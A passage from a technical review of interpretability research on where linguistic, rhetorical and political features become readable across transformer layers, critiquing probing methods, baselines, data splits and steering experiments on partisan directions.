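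The reply is convincing, but it means that every layer profile depends on the family of probes used. In the example, a probe that could multiply would have found the stance one layer earlier. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a principled reason for choosing some families over others. They show that two models that always produce the same output scores can still have final hidden vectors that differ by an affine transformation, which may stretch, rotate or shift them. A good family of probes should be able to read the same property from both models. They prove that the only simple families that meet this requirement are polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of two numbers. On a test of agreement between words in several Pythia models, a limited form of degree-2 probe raised AUC by 16.8 to 20.0 points over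 a linear one.

The theorem gives a reason beyond convention to use linear probes, but it concerns only the last layer and doesn't determine which degree to use at any depth. It is also a good reason to run a degree-2 probe alongside the linear one. If both peak at the same layer, the result is less likely to depend on the probe. The theorem counts against probes that use only a few selected numbers from each vector, as in the study of idioms in Llama and Gemma, because their success depends on the coordinates the model happens to use.

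### Information that moves to the last token

Suppose a researcher probes a decoder's vector at the final full stop of each text. At layer 0, that vector comes straight from the vocabulary table, so it is the same for every text and a probe can't do better than guessing. (GPT-2 adds a position vector at this layer, so a probe could use the length of the text.) But the mean of all the word vectors at layer 0 differs between texts and may already reveal the label.

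Suppose each token in the texts "Cap the rents." and "Free the rents." has a vector of two numbers. "Cap" is (2, 0), "free" is (−2, 0), "the" and "rents" are both (0, 1), and the full stop is (0, 2). In layer 1, attention weights all four tokens equally and adds their average to the full stop's vector.

| Vector | "Cap the rents." | "Free the rents." | AUC for stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop, layer 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.5 |
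| Mean of all tokens, layer 0 | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) | 1 |
| Full stop, layer 1 | (0.5, 3) | (−0.5, 3) | 1 |

A probe at the full stop cannot read stance at one layer but reads it perfectly at the next. This happens because attention has moved information about one word to the end of the text, not because the model has worked out the stance. In a real model, information about the relevant words may take many layers to get there, so the probe's accuracy would rise gradually. Bogdan's filler experiment fits this explanation, since the best layers became deeper when irrelevant words followed the text.

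Jawahar's data on BERT show a clear case of distortion. The probe read the marker at the start of the sentence. Between layers 1 and 4, the probe became far better at identifying which word from a list occurred in the sentence. The presence of a word is a surface feature, so growing abstraction cannot explain the rise. The marker had to collect the information from the other tokens.

*Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* compared this marker with the mean of the other tokens on five SentEval tasks. The choice affected which layer a feature was first readable at. For detecting two swapped neighbouring words, the mean reached an accuracy of 0.84 at layer 3, where the marker reached only 0.65. With a threshold of 0.80, the feature is first readable at layer 3 from the mean and at layer 5 from the marker. The gap was largest for sentence length,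 where the mean scored 0.70 at layer 7 and the marker 0.39. In the upper layers, full stops and the end-of-sentence marker retained information about their position, which probably helped the mean.

Averaging has its own drawbacks. It gives the probe access to the vocabulary of the whole text from layer 0, and it dilutes any signal carried by a single token. In the four-token example, "cap" contributes 0.5 to the first number of the mean, but in a text of 100 tokens it would contribute 0.02. Dilution may explain why the mean scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower than the marker at detecting swapped clauses in the last five layers of BERT. Swapping the clauses mainly changed the conjunction's vector.

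A researcher can check for movement of information between tokens by training a second probe on the same vectors to detect a plain feature, such as whether the text contains the word "cap". If the word curve and the stance curve rise together, movement is enough to explain both. If the stance curve keeps rising after the word curve has levelled off, the case for abstraction is stronger. Reporting results from both the last token and the mean over tokens also helps, because they tend to err in opposite directions at the early layers.

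### The context around a word

Studies of single words avoid some of these problems, but the researcher still has to decide what the model reads along with the word. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested how much this matters, using 58 properties of English words from a database of psychological studies and text counts. Some were based on people's ratings, such as how pleasant a word is or how strongly it suggests a smell. Others were word frequencies, or how quickly and accurately people recognise a word.

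The ten models were five encoders with 24 layers, including BERT-large, and five decoders with 24 to 64 layers, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. For each property, model and layer, Tikhomirova and Wulff trained linear regressions on random samples of 4,000 words and tested them on held-out words. They obtained each word's vector in three ways.

| Method | What the model reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
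| Isolated | The word alone | Lowest scores, with sharper and later peaks |
| Template | "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" | Higher scores and flatter profiles |
| Averaged | 50 web sentences containing the word, with the word's vectors averaged | Highest scores, also with flat profiles |

Providing context improved the scores for all 58 properties. The median gain was 0.106 in $R^2$, the share of the variation in a property that the regression predicts. With context, the scores also stayed within 80% to 90% of their peak through large parts of the network. Researchers studying the same models would therefore find meaning concentrated in a few fairly late layers if they used only isolated words, but spread widely if they used sentences. Tikhomirova and Wulff report that the choice of method made about as much difference as the choice of model.

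Isolated words may be a particularly poor test for decoders. Some decoders add no opening marker, so the word is the first token, and the first token's vector can become extremely long in the middle layers. Averaging a word's vectors over 50 sentences reduces noise from individual contexts, but it also blends the senses of an ambiguous word, so the vector for "cap" would mix the meanings "hat" and "limit".

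With all three methods, the final layer was never the most selective for any property in any model. In decoders, only 0.86% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the network. In encoders, the last fifth contained 7.41% of the best layers by selectivity but 29.66% by plain $R^2$.

This gap comes from how the study defined selectivity. Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffled the ratings between words and subtracted the resulting $R^2$ from the real one. A regression trained on shuffled ratings cannot predict the ratings of new words, and if it fits the noise closely, its $R^2$ on those words is well below zero. In this study it ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Suppose one layer has a real $R^2$ of 0.50 and a shuffled one of −0.05, while another has 0.45 and −0.20. The second layer predicts the property less well but has higher selectivity (0.65 compared with 0.55). This version of selectivity favours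 layers where the regression overfits more. Plain $R^2$ on held-out words better indicates where a property is most readable, and by that measure the late layers of encoders do fairly well.

The order of the properties was more stable than the shape of the profiles. Tikhomirova and Wulff gave each property a centre of mass, which is its average layer weighted by selectivity, much like Tenney's centre of gravity. Word frequency came early, while concreteness and emotional and sensory properties came later. With averaged sentences, the rank correlation between any two models was above 0.30, and it reached above 0.70 between models of the same type. The correlations were noisier with isolated words.

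Even with these correlations, two models can often order properties differently. If the positions are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.30 means that two models put a pair of properties in the same order about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. At 0.70 they agree about 75% of the time. The 58 properties also overlap heavily. Ten measure frequency, and familiarity and recognition speed are closely related to it. The correlations held up without the frequency measures and the measures of how varied a word's contexts are, so frequency counts alone don't produce the shared order. The results are good evidence that models tend to order properties from how common a word is to what people associate with it. Since every property belongs to single words, the study doesn't test an order from words to arguments.

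### Labels with more than one explanation

Even a perfect probe can only learn whatever distinguishes the labels in its data. If the texts in favour of rent control come from tenants' newsletters and the texts against it from landlords' magazines, then stance, author, topic, date and vocabulary may all predict the label equally well. Probe accuracy varies across layers differently for each of these features, so a probe that relies on vocabulary instead of stance, for example, can peak at a different layer as well as score higher.

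Label errors can have the same effect. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* found that SentEval's subject-number task labels many singular names, including "Zeus", "Jess" and "Lois", as plural because they end in "s". A probe can match these labels by detecting the final "s", a surface feature. The paper therefore excluded the task from its analysis, but the task is part of Jawahar's evidence for where BERT represents meaning.

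A word-count baseline measures how well vocabulary alone predicts the label. The researcher trains a classifier on how often each word occurs in a text, without using the language model. If this classifier reaches an AUC of 0.93 and the probe's best layer reaches 0.94, the probe provides almost no evidence that the model represents anything beyond vocabulary. However, subtracting the baseline from the probe's score can hide a real contribution, for the reason Hewitt and colleagues gave. A better test is to train one classifier on both the word counts and the layer's vector, and measure how much the vector improves on the counts alone at each layer.

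Word counts ignore word order and context, so a second baseline uses a model with random weights. Voita and Titov randomized all the weights above ELMo's word vectors and repeated seven tasks. The scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Task | Word vectors | Layer 1, random weights | Layer 1, trained | Share of the gain with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 68% |
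| Phrases | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 16% |
| Grammatical dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 72% |
| Named entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 44% |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 31% |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 27% |
| Relations between nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 69% |

For dependencies, random weights produce nearly three quarters of the improvement from layer 0 to layer 1. A random layer still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and the probe can learn to use them. An early rise in a profile may therefore show only that context has become available. The random model's description lengths for layers 1 and 2 were almost identical, so the difference between those layers in the trained model reflects training. The baseline should have the same architecture as the model under study, because random weights can behave differently in a deep transformer. In the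 last layer, for example, Jawahar's probe predicted sentence length better from a random copy of BERT than from the trained one.

Neither baseline rules out the possibility that the probe recognises authors rather than stance. Suppose a collection has 20 authors who each wrote 50 texts and never changed their stance. If the researcher splits the texts at random, every author will almost certainly appear in both the training and the test set, and a probe that identifies authors can get every label right. If the researcher instead keeps all of each author's texts in the same set, that probe will do no better than chance on the test set. Collections of congressional tweets have this problem because nearly every author belongs to a single party throughout.

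The following invented profile shows how the choice can reverse a conclusion about depth.

| Relative depth | AUC, texts divided at random | AUC, authors kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

With a random split, stance seems most readable near the start, because an author's favourite words are easiest to read there. If no author appears in both the training and test sets, the best of the three depths is 0.7. Texts can also be split by topic. A probe for political left and right trained on texts about taxes and immigration should still work on texts about rent control if it has found something general. Bogdan's test applied this idea to single facts by training on plant-eating animals and testing on meat-eating ones. Researchers can also split by date, training on earlier texts and testing on later ones, provided that both periods contain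 both labels.

When such a split isn't possible, a control task can target the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that relied only on position should do about equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on did better on the real labels, by an average AUC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A study of ideology could similarly shuffle party labels within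 each topic.

### A checklist for layer profiles

- Which vector did the probe read? If it was the last token, look for a curve for some plain word or fact at the same token.
- Could the probe have memorised the words? A large non-linear probe needs a control task or a description length, and a degree-2 probe is a useful comparison for a linear one.
- How high do word counts alone score, and how much does each layer add to them?
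- What does the profile look like for the same architecture with random weights?
- Did the same authors, topics or sentence templates appear in both training and test data?
- For single words, does the peak stay in place when the surrounding text changes?
- Is the peak higher than its neighbours by more than the variation between seeds? If several layers score about the same, the honest result is a range of layers.
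- Does the conclusion go beyond reading? Showing that the model uses a feature takes an intervention.

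## Where do discourse, argument and rhetoric become readable?

Dozens of the studies reviewed in *The Grammar of Transformers* reported where syntax was most readable, but only a handful of studies provide evidence on discourse, argument and rhetoric, and they used different tasks and methods. (Li and Subramani's late-layer result for discourse is missing from their published paper.) The available results suggest that relations between neighbouring clauses become readable well before the middle of a network and that some rhetorical wording is readable almost immediately. Persuasion and legal principles seem to be most readable in late layers, but the length of the texts may explain this better than abstraction does.

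### Coherence and discourse relations

Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, tested seven 12-layer models, including BERT and GPT-2, on seven tasks. Three tasks concerned the flow of a text: picking the next sentence from four candidates, restoring the order of three to seven shuffled sentences, and choosing the better of two endings for a short story. A fourth was to predict the connective, such as "although", between two clauses. The other three came from rhetorical structure theory, which describes a text as a tree of clauses joined by labelled relations. The probe had to find where each clause ended, identify the main clause in a pair, and identify the relation between the two.

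For most models and tasks, scores rose and fell from layer to layer instead of building to a single peak. The best layers also varied by model, with BERT scoring highest overall at layers 7 to 10 and ELECTRA, another encoder, in its last three. Only the story-ending task became easier with depth in every model. Restoring sentence order was hard at any depth, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 at best.

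Pooling may account for some of the differences between models. On most tasks, the probe used the marker token at the start of the text for BERT and ALBERT, and the average of each sentence's tokens for the other five models. BERT and ALBERT also performed worst in the early layers, as we would expect if information takes several layers to reach the marker.

Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, tested 23 newer decoders on about 224,000 pairs of text spans in 13 languages. The probe had to choose one of 17 relations for each pair. Probes that used all of a model's layers at once beat a classifier trained specifically for the task by up to 10.3 percentage points, but that classifier was right only 47.9% of the time.

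The layer profiles come from Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model with 40 layers. Accuracy rose quickly and levelled off around layers 10 to 15, a relative depth of 0.25 to 0.38. It then fell slightly for most languages and by nearly half for Turkish and Thai. Contrasts and concessions were among the easiest relations to read, and accuracy on them peaked around layers 10 to 20. Explanation and evaluation, which are closer to what people usually mean by argument, scored poorly at every depth.

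These probes use attention scores rather than the residual stream. Their inputs are each head's highest score within each span and between the two spans. The late decline in their accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the stream has lost the relation. If a head at layer 12 links a conclusion to its premise, it can write the link into the stream, where later layers can still read it. The attention scores at layer 30 show only which tokens layer 30 draws on.

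Probes can also use wording to classify discourse relations. In "Landlords raised rents again, so the city must cap them", the word "so" largely reveals how the two clauses are related. Eichin and colleagues note that relations with a connective are considerably easier to classify than those without one. A layer profile that combines relations with and without connectives therefore partly measures how early a probe can recognise a few common words.

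### Metaphor

*The Geometry of Metaphor* (Li, Andersen and Lewis, 2026) used pairs of sentences with the same adjective, such as the literal "The skin is dry" and the metaphoric "The wit is dry", to find where seven decoders represent the difference. Each model saw four labelled examples and then had to label a new sentence as literal or metaphoric. The researchers used activation patching between the two sentences in a pair, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how much each patch changed the answer.

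Three places had a strong effect: the word that differed, the full stop at the end of the sentence, and the final colon, where the model gives its answer. The full stop is the most informative because it is the same in both sentences, so any difference in its vector must come from earlier words.

The most influential layer at the full stop was 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 19 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B both have 80 layers, but their most influential layers were 28 and 52, or relative depths of 0.35 and 0.65. A metaphor can therefore have its largest effect at very different depths, even in models with the same number of layers. These are the layers where the full stop's vector most affects the answer, and a probe may detect metaphor best at other layers.

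Li and colleagues then searched the chosen layer for a small set of directions that encoded the distinction. Replacing only that part of the vector flipped 64% to 84% of answers in held-out examples, depending on the model.

It is less clear whether the directions represent metaphor in general. In the adjective pairs, the metaphorical sentence often has an abstract noun ("wit", "idea") and the literal one a physical noun ("skin", "sunlight"), so the model could rely on how abstract the noun is. A second set used pairs such as "The breeze is ice" and "The breeze is cold", where the model could instead rely on whether the final word is a noun or an adjective. Neither shortcut works for both sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction learned from the second set worked at least as well on the adjective sentences as one learned from those sentences. The reverse transfer was weaker. This is reasonable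 evidence for a shared feature, but only in very short sentences with a fixed structure.

### Parallel phrases and parallel stories

*When Models Know More Than They Say* tested two kinds of analogy, rhetorical and narrative, in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. The rhetorical analogies came from 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, in which an expert had marked phrases that echo one another, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". The narrative analogies came from short stories written to illustrate proverbs. Two stories counted as analogous if they illustrated the same proverb, even if their characters and settings had nothing in common.

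For each phrase or story, a probe ranked a list of candidates by how well they matched it. The score was mean average precision, which is 1 if every correct candidate comes before every wrong one. For example, if the two correct candidates are in first and fourth place, the precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, so the average is 0.75.

The probes read the average vector of each phrase or story. For the sermons, they scored 0.73 to 0.75 at layers 0 to 2 and peaked at 0.93 to 0.94 at layers 8 and 9. Ranking the candidates only by their distance in the text from the original phrase, without using the model, scored 0.984. This worked because parallel phrases are usually close together, while the wrong candidates came from anywhere else in the same sermon. The probes' higher scores at layers 8 and 9 therefore may not show that a rhetorical feature becomes readable halfway through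 the network.

The distance result also suggests another reason why the probe might improve across layers. As attention mixes each token with its context, neighbouring phrases pick up much of the same information, which makes their closeness easier to detect from their vectors. The probe could therefore improve even if the model never represented the parallel.

The paper's main claim is that the model contains rhetorical information that prompting fails to elicit. When prompted to score the candidates, the instruction-following Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters reached only 0.18 and 0.17, while the best probe trained on all the layers of the 1B model reached 0.93. But the prompts presented the candidates in random order to remove clues about position, which the probes could still use, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from hidden rhetorical knowledge. GPT-5.2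 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.9 when prompted, so the task can be done without those clues.

On the stories, the probes scored between 0.33 and 0.35 at every layer. The paper concludes that information about narrative parallels is spread evenly across the layers, but a simpler reading is that the probes found hardly any. The prompted 1B model also scored 0.35, and it ranked the correct story above a wrong one in only 49% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The lists for probes and prompts may have differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 0.35 is close to guessing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82, so a layer-by-layer profile of a larger model would be much more informative. Bogdan's probes of a 3B model could recognise analogies between pairs of objects, but each analogy fits in one sentence.

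### Persuasion and legal principles

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, probed Llama-3.2-3B to detect whether one speaker in a conversation had persuaded the other, and whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. They trained the probes on about 100 synthetic conversations per class. Persuasion was most readable at layer 26, close to the top of the network. They used the same layer for the three kinds of appeal, so their results don't show where those are most readable.

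We would expect a late peak from these texts even if persuasion were a simple feature. The researchers usually applied the probe after each turn, when the decisive words could be many turns back. Bogdan's filler experiment showed that such distance moves the best layers deeper.

The probe may also have relied partly on tone. In one real conversation, a speaker refused to donate to charity, and its estimate of the probability of persuasion dropped sharply. The estimate rose again in the last two turns, when the speakers exchanged pleasantries such as "Have a nice day!"

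Appeals are also hard to label consistently. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed at 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore judged the probe by how closely its results matched GPT-4's, which makes it hard to say what a higher score would mean.

Another test looked for legal principles using 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases. Claude Opus 4.5 rated how much each opinion relied on five principles, such as free expression and due process. Several open models then received the facts of each case, the names of the five principles and a question about how the Court should rule. At every layer, a regression was fitted to predict the ratings from the last token of this prompt.

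With only 49 cases and thousands of numbers per vector, overfitting is a serious risk, so the important comparison is with regressions fitted to shuffled ratings. Regressions on the instruction-following models beat the shuffled version more than 99% of the time, except for the largest Qwen model, but those on the base models did not beat it consistently. Scores were generally higher in later layers.

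Base models may still have legal concepts despite this result. At the end of a question, an instruction-following model is about to answer, so the last token's vector may already contain the principles it will name. A base model may represent the same principles at the tokens that describe the case, but not at the last token. Testing whether base models lack these concepts or represent them elsewhere would require probing the tokens that describe the facts, before the prompt mentions any principle.

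### A style that is readable at layer 1

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) provide the clearest counterexample to the idea that socially meaningful features appear late. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in two ways. One version used features that linguists associate with women's language, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I" and neutral adjectives.

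In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a linear probe on the averaged token vectors distinguished the two versions with an accuracy of 0.962 at layer 1. Accuracy peaked at 0.988 at layer 5 and stayed above 0.96 up to the last layer. Counting words such as "maybe" and "we" would probably be enough to tell the versions apart, because the rewriting deliberately changed how often they occurred. The probe doesn't need to represent the social association with gender.

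Accuracy at layer 0 was about 0.50, although the average of the word vectors should already show which words a request contains. A probe for the gender of a name at the end of the request was also at chance. Both probes would perform at chance if they had read a single token that was the same in every prompt, so the vectors at layer 0 may not have been true averages. In either case, the wording was readable after one layer.

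### Is rhetoric one feature or several?

Rhetoric includes both hedging, which is a matter of wording, and echoes between two phrases, which depend on how the phrases relate. There is no reason to expect these features to have the same layer profile. The four most detailed profiles from recent decoders are also hard to compare because the probes read different things and had different baselines.

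| Feature | What the probe read | Best layers | Difference from other layers | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-associated wording | Average over the request | 5 of 28 | Less than 0.03 above any layer from 1 onwards | Guessing: 0.50 |
| Discourse relations | Attention scores | About 10–15 of 40 | Later layers about 5–10% lower in most languages | Trained classifier: 47.9% |
| Parallel phrases | Average over each phrase | 8–9 of 16 | Up to 0.04 above layers 10–15 | Distance alone: 0.984 |
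| Parallel stories | Average over each story | No clear peak | At most 0.02 between layers | Similarity of vectors, without training: 0.32 |

The table suggests that wording is readable in early layers and that relations between parts of a text need more layers. It doesn't establish this, because the features come from different models and the result for parallel phrases may reflect only distance.

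Many rhetorical techniques combine wording and structure. An emotional appeal for rent control might use the word "heartbreaking", or it might describe an eviction in neutral terms and leave the reader to react. A probe trained on both can succeed in an early layer by detecting emotional words, even if the neutral descriptions become readable as appeals only in much later layers. Reporting a single layer for "emotional appeals" would hide this difference.

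None of these studies directly tests whether a probe can identify which statement supports which. One could test this with sentences in which neither the vocabulary nor the clause order reveals the answer.

| Sentence | Connective | First clause | Are rising rents the reason for a cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents are rising, so the city must cap rents. | so | Rise | Yes |
| The city must cap rents, so rents are rising. | so | Cap | No |
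| The city must cap rents because rents are rising. | because | Cap | Yes |
| Rents are rising because the city must cap rents. | because | Rise | No |

Each connective and each clause order appears once with each answer, so a probe has to combine the two. The same neutral sentence could follow all four versions, with the probe applied to its full stop, so that the last word doesn't reveal the answer. The experiment would need many topics, with some kept for testing. Separate probes could track the connective and the clause order at the same token. If a linear probe could recover the direction of support only some layers after both the connective and the order were readable, distance alone would not explain the delay, and the result would be better evidence that the model works out the structure of an argument in its deeper layers.

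## Where does political ideology become readable?

Ideology is the most abstract of the seven levels of language, so it should become readable last if deeper layers held more abstract features. In most studies, probes detect it well from about the middle of the network onwards. What they detect is less clear, because an ideology can belong to a text, its author, or a persona that a prompt tells the model to adopt.

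### Text, author and persona

A speaker's ideology, the ideology a text expresses, and what a model associates with the speaker's name can differ. The Republican senator Rand Paul has a clear ideology, but the "Happy Festivus" he tweets every December, the greeting of a joke holiday, expresses none. The sentence "Landlords raised rents again, so the city must cap them" leans left whoever writes it. If a prompt asks for a statement by a named senator, the statement doesn't exist yet, so a probe can only pick up what the model associates with the name.

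A model needs different information to identify the politics of a text, its author or a named person. For a text, it may have to combine a judgement with the target of that judgement. An author's party can show in topics, hashtags or style, even when the text makes no argument. A named person's politics is a fact the model has to recall. There is therefore no reason to expect all three to become readable at the same depth.

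### The party behind a tweet

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) gives the most detailed layer profile. Tam ran 190,491 tweets that sitting members of the US Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023 through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. At each layer, Tam trained a linear probe to predict each member's party from the last token's vector.

| Layers | Cross-validated AUC for the author's party |
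|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 | Above 0.92 |
| 18 | 0.935 |
| Last | 0.945 |

Tam concludes that the earliest layers capture little beyond surface word cues, that an abstract political representation forms in layers 5 to 13, and that it is stable from layer 14. How readable party is levels off in the second half of the layers. It peaks at the last layer but is only about 0.02 higher there than at layer 14, so it would be misleading to say that party becomes readable late.

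The first half doesn't show that anything abstract is forming, because last-token profiles start low for almost any feature. The two parties discuss different topics in different words, so the probe would probably do well at layer 2 if the last token already held the tweet's word cues. A score near chance there suggests that the cues haven't reached that token yet.

A word-count baseline would show how much of the later rise comes from vocabulary, but Tam doesn't report one. Tam also doesn't report keeping each author's tweets together when splitting the data. Congress has 535 voting members at a time, so even with turnover the average member must have contributed well over a hundred tweets, enough for a probe to learn individual members' habits.

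Another of Tam's results makes this worry more serious. When prompted to name the author's party from a single tweet, the model was right only 64.4% of the time. Tam attributes part of the gap between this figure and the probe's to tweets without partisan content, which supposedly lower accuracy without penalising AUC. In fact they lower both, though AUC by less. Suppose that a share $q$ of each party's tweets carries no signal, and that a perfect reader guesses on those and gets the rest right. Its accuracy is $1 - q/2$. If it gives the uninformative tweets scores in the middle, it can misrank a pair only when neither tweet has a signal, so

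$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{q^2}{2}$$

An accuracy of 64.4% would mean that $q$ is 0.71, and the AUC could then be no higher than 0.75. The probe's AUC was 0.935, so uninformative tweets alone can't explain the gap. The model may have answered badly on tweets it could have classified, or the probe may use cues that have little to do with a tweet's politics. The probe was also trained on roughly 150,000 labelled tweets, whereas the prompted model relied on its earlier training.

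### One direction or many

Tam also tried a simpler direction at layer 18, the difference between the average Republican and the average Democratic vector. Its AUC was only 0.715, and Tam infers from this that partisanship takes up several dimensions. This doesn't follow, because the trained probe also uses a single direction.

A two-number example shows how the gap can arise. Suppose the average Republican activation is (1, 1) and the average Democratic one is (−1, −1). The first number varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 10, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the averages points along (1, 1), so a probe along that direction adds the noisy first number to the cleaner second one. If both numbers vary normally, this probe has an AUC of 0.61, while a probe that ignores the first number has an AUC above 0.99.

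SAEs give a closer look at what the probe may be using. Tam trained one per layer, each with a dictionary of 32,768 directions, at most 64 of which could be active at once. At layer 18, a probe using only the SAE features scored 0.911, compared with 0.935 for one using the full activations. By the last layer, both scored about 0.94. Tam explains this as partisanship being spread over many directions in early layers and concentrated in fewer in later ones, though the SAEs may also have captured some layers better than others.

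Of the ten features with the most weight in the layer-18 probe, five had recognisable political content. One responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and Republicans wrote all 30 of the tweets that activated it most. Another responded to voting rights and democracy, and Democrats wrote all of its top 30 tweets. A sixth feature responded to angry rhetoric from both parties, and its top 30 tweets were split 16 to 14 between them.

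The five features detect more than common words, but they mix stance with topic. Democrats tweet about voting rights more often than Republicans do, so a feature that detected only that topic would also show a heavily Democratic split. Separating stance from topic would require tweets from both parties on the same topic.

### Pushing the model left and right

To test whether the direction affects output, Tam removed or amplified it at layer 18 while the model completed 150 prompts. Layer 18 was a compromise, since the direction was stable by then and 14 layers remained for a change to take effect. The added vectors were 15% to 30% as long as the activation. The table paraphrases five of the published completions.

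| Prompt | Direction removed | Steered left | Steered right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Be a step back for patients and doctors | Give every American insurance | Be a nightmare for taxpayers |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Help low-paid workers but might cost jobs | Bring workers long-term benefits | Cost the average family $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Cause a public health crisis | Be reckless | Raise costs for people who are already ill |
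| Packing the Supreme Court would be | A disaster for democracy | A grave threat to democracy | A power grab by Trump, though a larger court is constitutional |
| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate | The progressive wing of his party | The radical left |

Three of the five moved as expected. On Obamacare, the model opposed repeal whichever way Tam steered it. On the Supreme Court, steering left produced opposition to adding judges, which is more often a conservative position. The steered model also invented quotations, attributing the "grave threat" to Barack Obama and a claim about tax increases to a Republican congressman.

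Steering also changed some answers to prompts that didn't explicitly mention politics. When asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle if steered left, and cheaper cities such as Oklahoma City and Omaha if steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed.

Removing the direction often failed to produce neutral text. Tam suggests that the model may lean left in general, that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what was removed. A general left lean can't explain the Medicare completion, which leans right, but the other two explanations fit all five examples.

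The experiment shows that the direction can change political content, but not how reliably it does so, because Tam reports neither a success rate over the 150 prompts nor a comparison with random directions of the same length. Tam steered at only one layer, so the experiment also doesn't show what steering would do at other depths.

### Before and after instruction training

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares this Instruct model with its base version, which did not get the extra training to follow instructions and give acceptable answers. Tam gave both versions 84 prompts and measured how far their activations at layer 18 lay along the direction derived from the tweets, with positive scores on the Republican side.

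The scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the Instruct model, whose answers were consistently balanced. The five political features from the earlier study were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. When Tam added individual feature directions at layer 18, the base model's answers shifted to the corresponding politics, while the Instruct model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that the extra training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the output.

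The direction still has some connection to the Instruct model's positions, because the earlier study changed them in the same model by amplifying the full direction. Tam accepts this and calls the neutrality fragile. The evidence about the base model is weaker, because the probe's direction came from the Instruct model alone. Tam acknowledges that this means the base model's scores can't be interpreted as left or right.

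Chat formatting may also explain the narrower range more simply. The Instruct model's replies often restart the sentence in the prompt instead of continuing it, which suggests that it received each prompt as a chat message. If Tam read the activations at the last token, that token would have been the same formatting token every time, which alone could make the activations more alike.

The scores are a questionable measure of ideology outside the tweets. The Instruct model's answers were neutral, yet they averaged 0.169, about twice the average for Republican tweets (0.080). Tam traces 68% of this offset to a constant that the SAE learned from the tweets. Most of the features' contribution came from one that responds to numbered points, statistics and formal language, and 18 of the 20 tweets that activated it most were Republican. The party direction therefore partly measures format, so vocabulary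 and style are more likely to explain some of the probe's success.

Tam compared the two versions only at layer 18 of 32, so the study can't show whether instruction training changes the depth at which ideology becomes readable. Rizwan compared base and instruction-following models on sentence meaning and found that they were almost identical up to about mid-depth. Tam's layer is just beyond that point.

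### Lawmakers by name

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) studied personas by asking three 32-layer models to generate a statement by a named US politician. They supplied the first words of the answer, "In 2019, [name] said that", and probed the activations at the end of this prompt, before the model had written anything.

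The label was the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard political science measure based on recorded votes. The method gives every lawmaker a position in a space with few dimensions and adjusts the positions until they reproduce those votes as well as possible. If two senators vote the same way on 95 of 100 bills and a third joins them on only 20, the first two end up close together and the third far away. The first dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The scores describe how lawmakers vote, regardless of the language they use.

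Kim and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each of a model's 1,024 attention heads. The heads in an attention block work in parallel, and each collects its own mixture of information from earlier tokens. The probes predicted the scores of 552 lawmakers, including the president, and were tested on lawmakers outside their training data.

| Model | Best head's layer | Rank correlation | Layers of the ten best heads |
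|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 15 | 0.854 | Nine in 14–18, one in 26 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 16 | 0.846 | Eight in 11–18, the others in 22 and 27 |
| Vicuna-7b | 24 | 0.861 | Spread over 14–29 |

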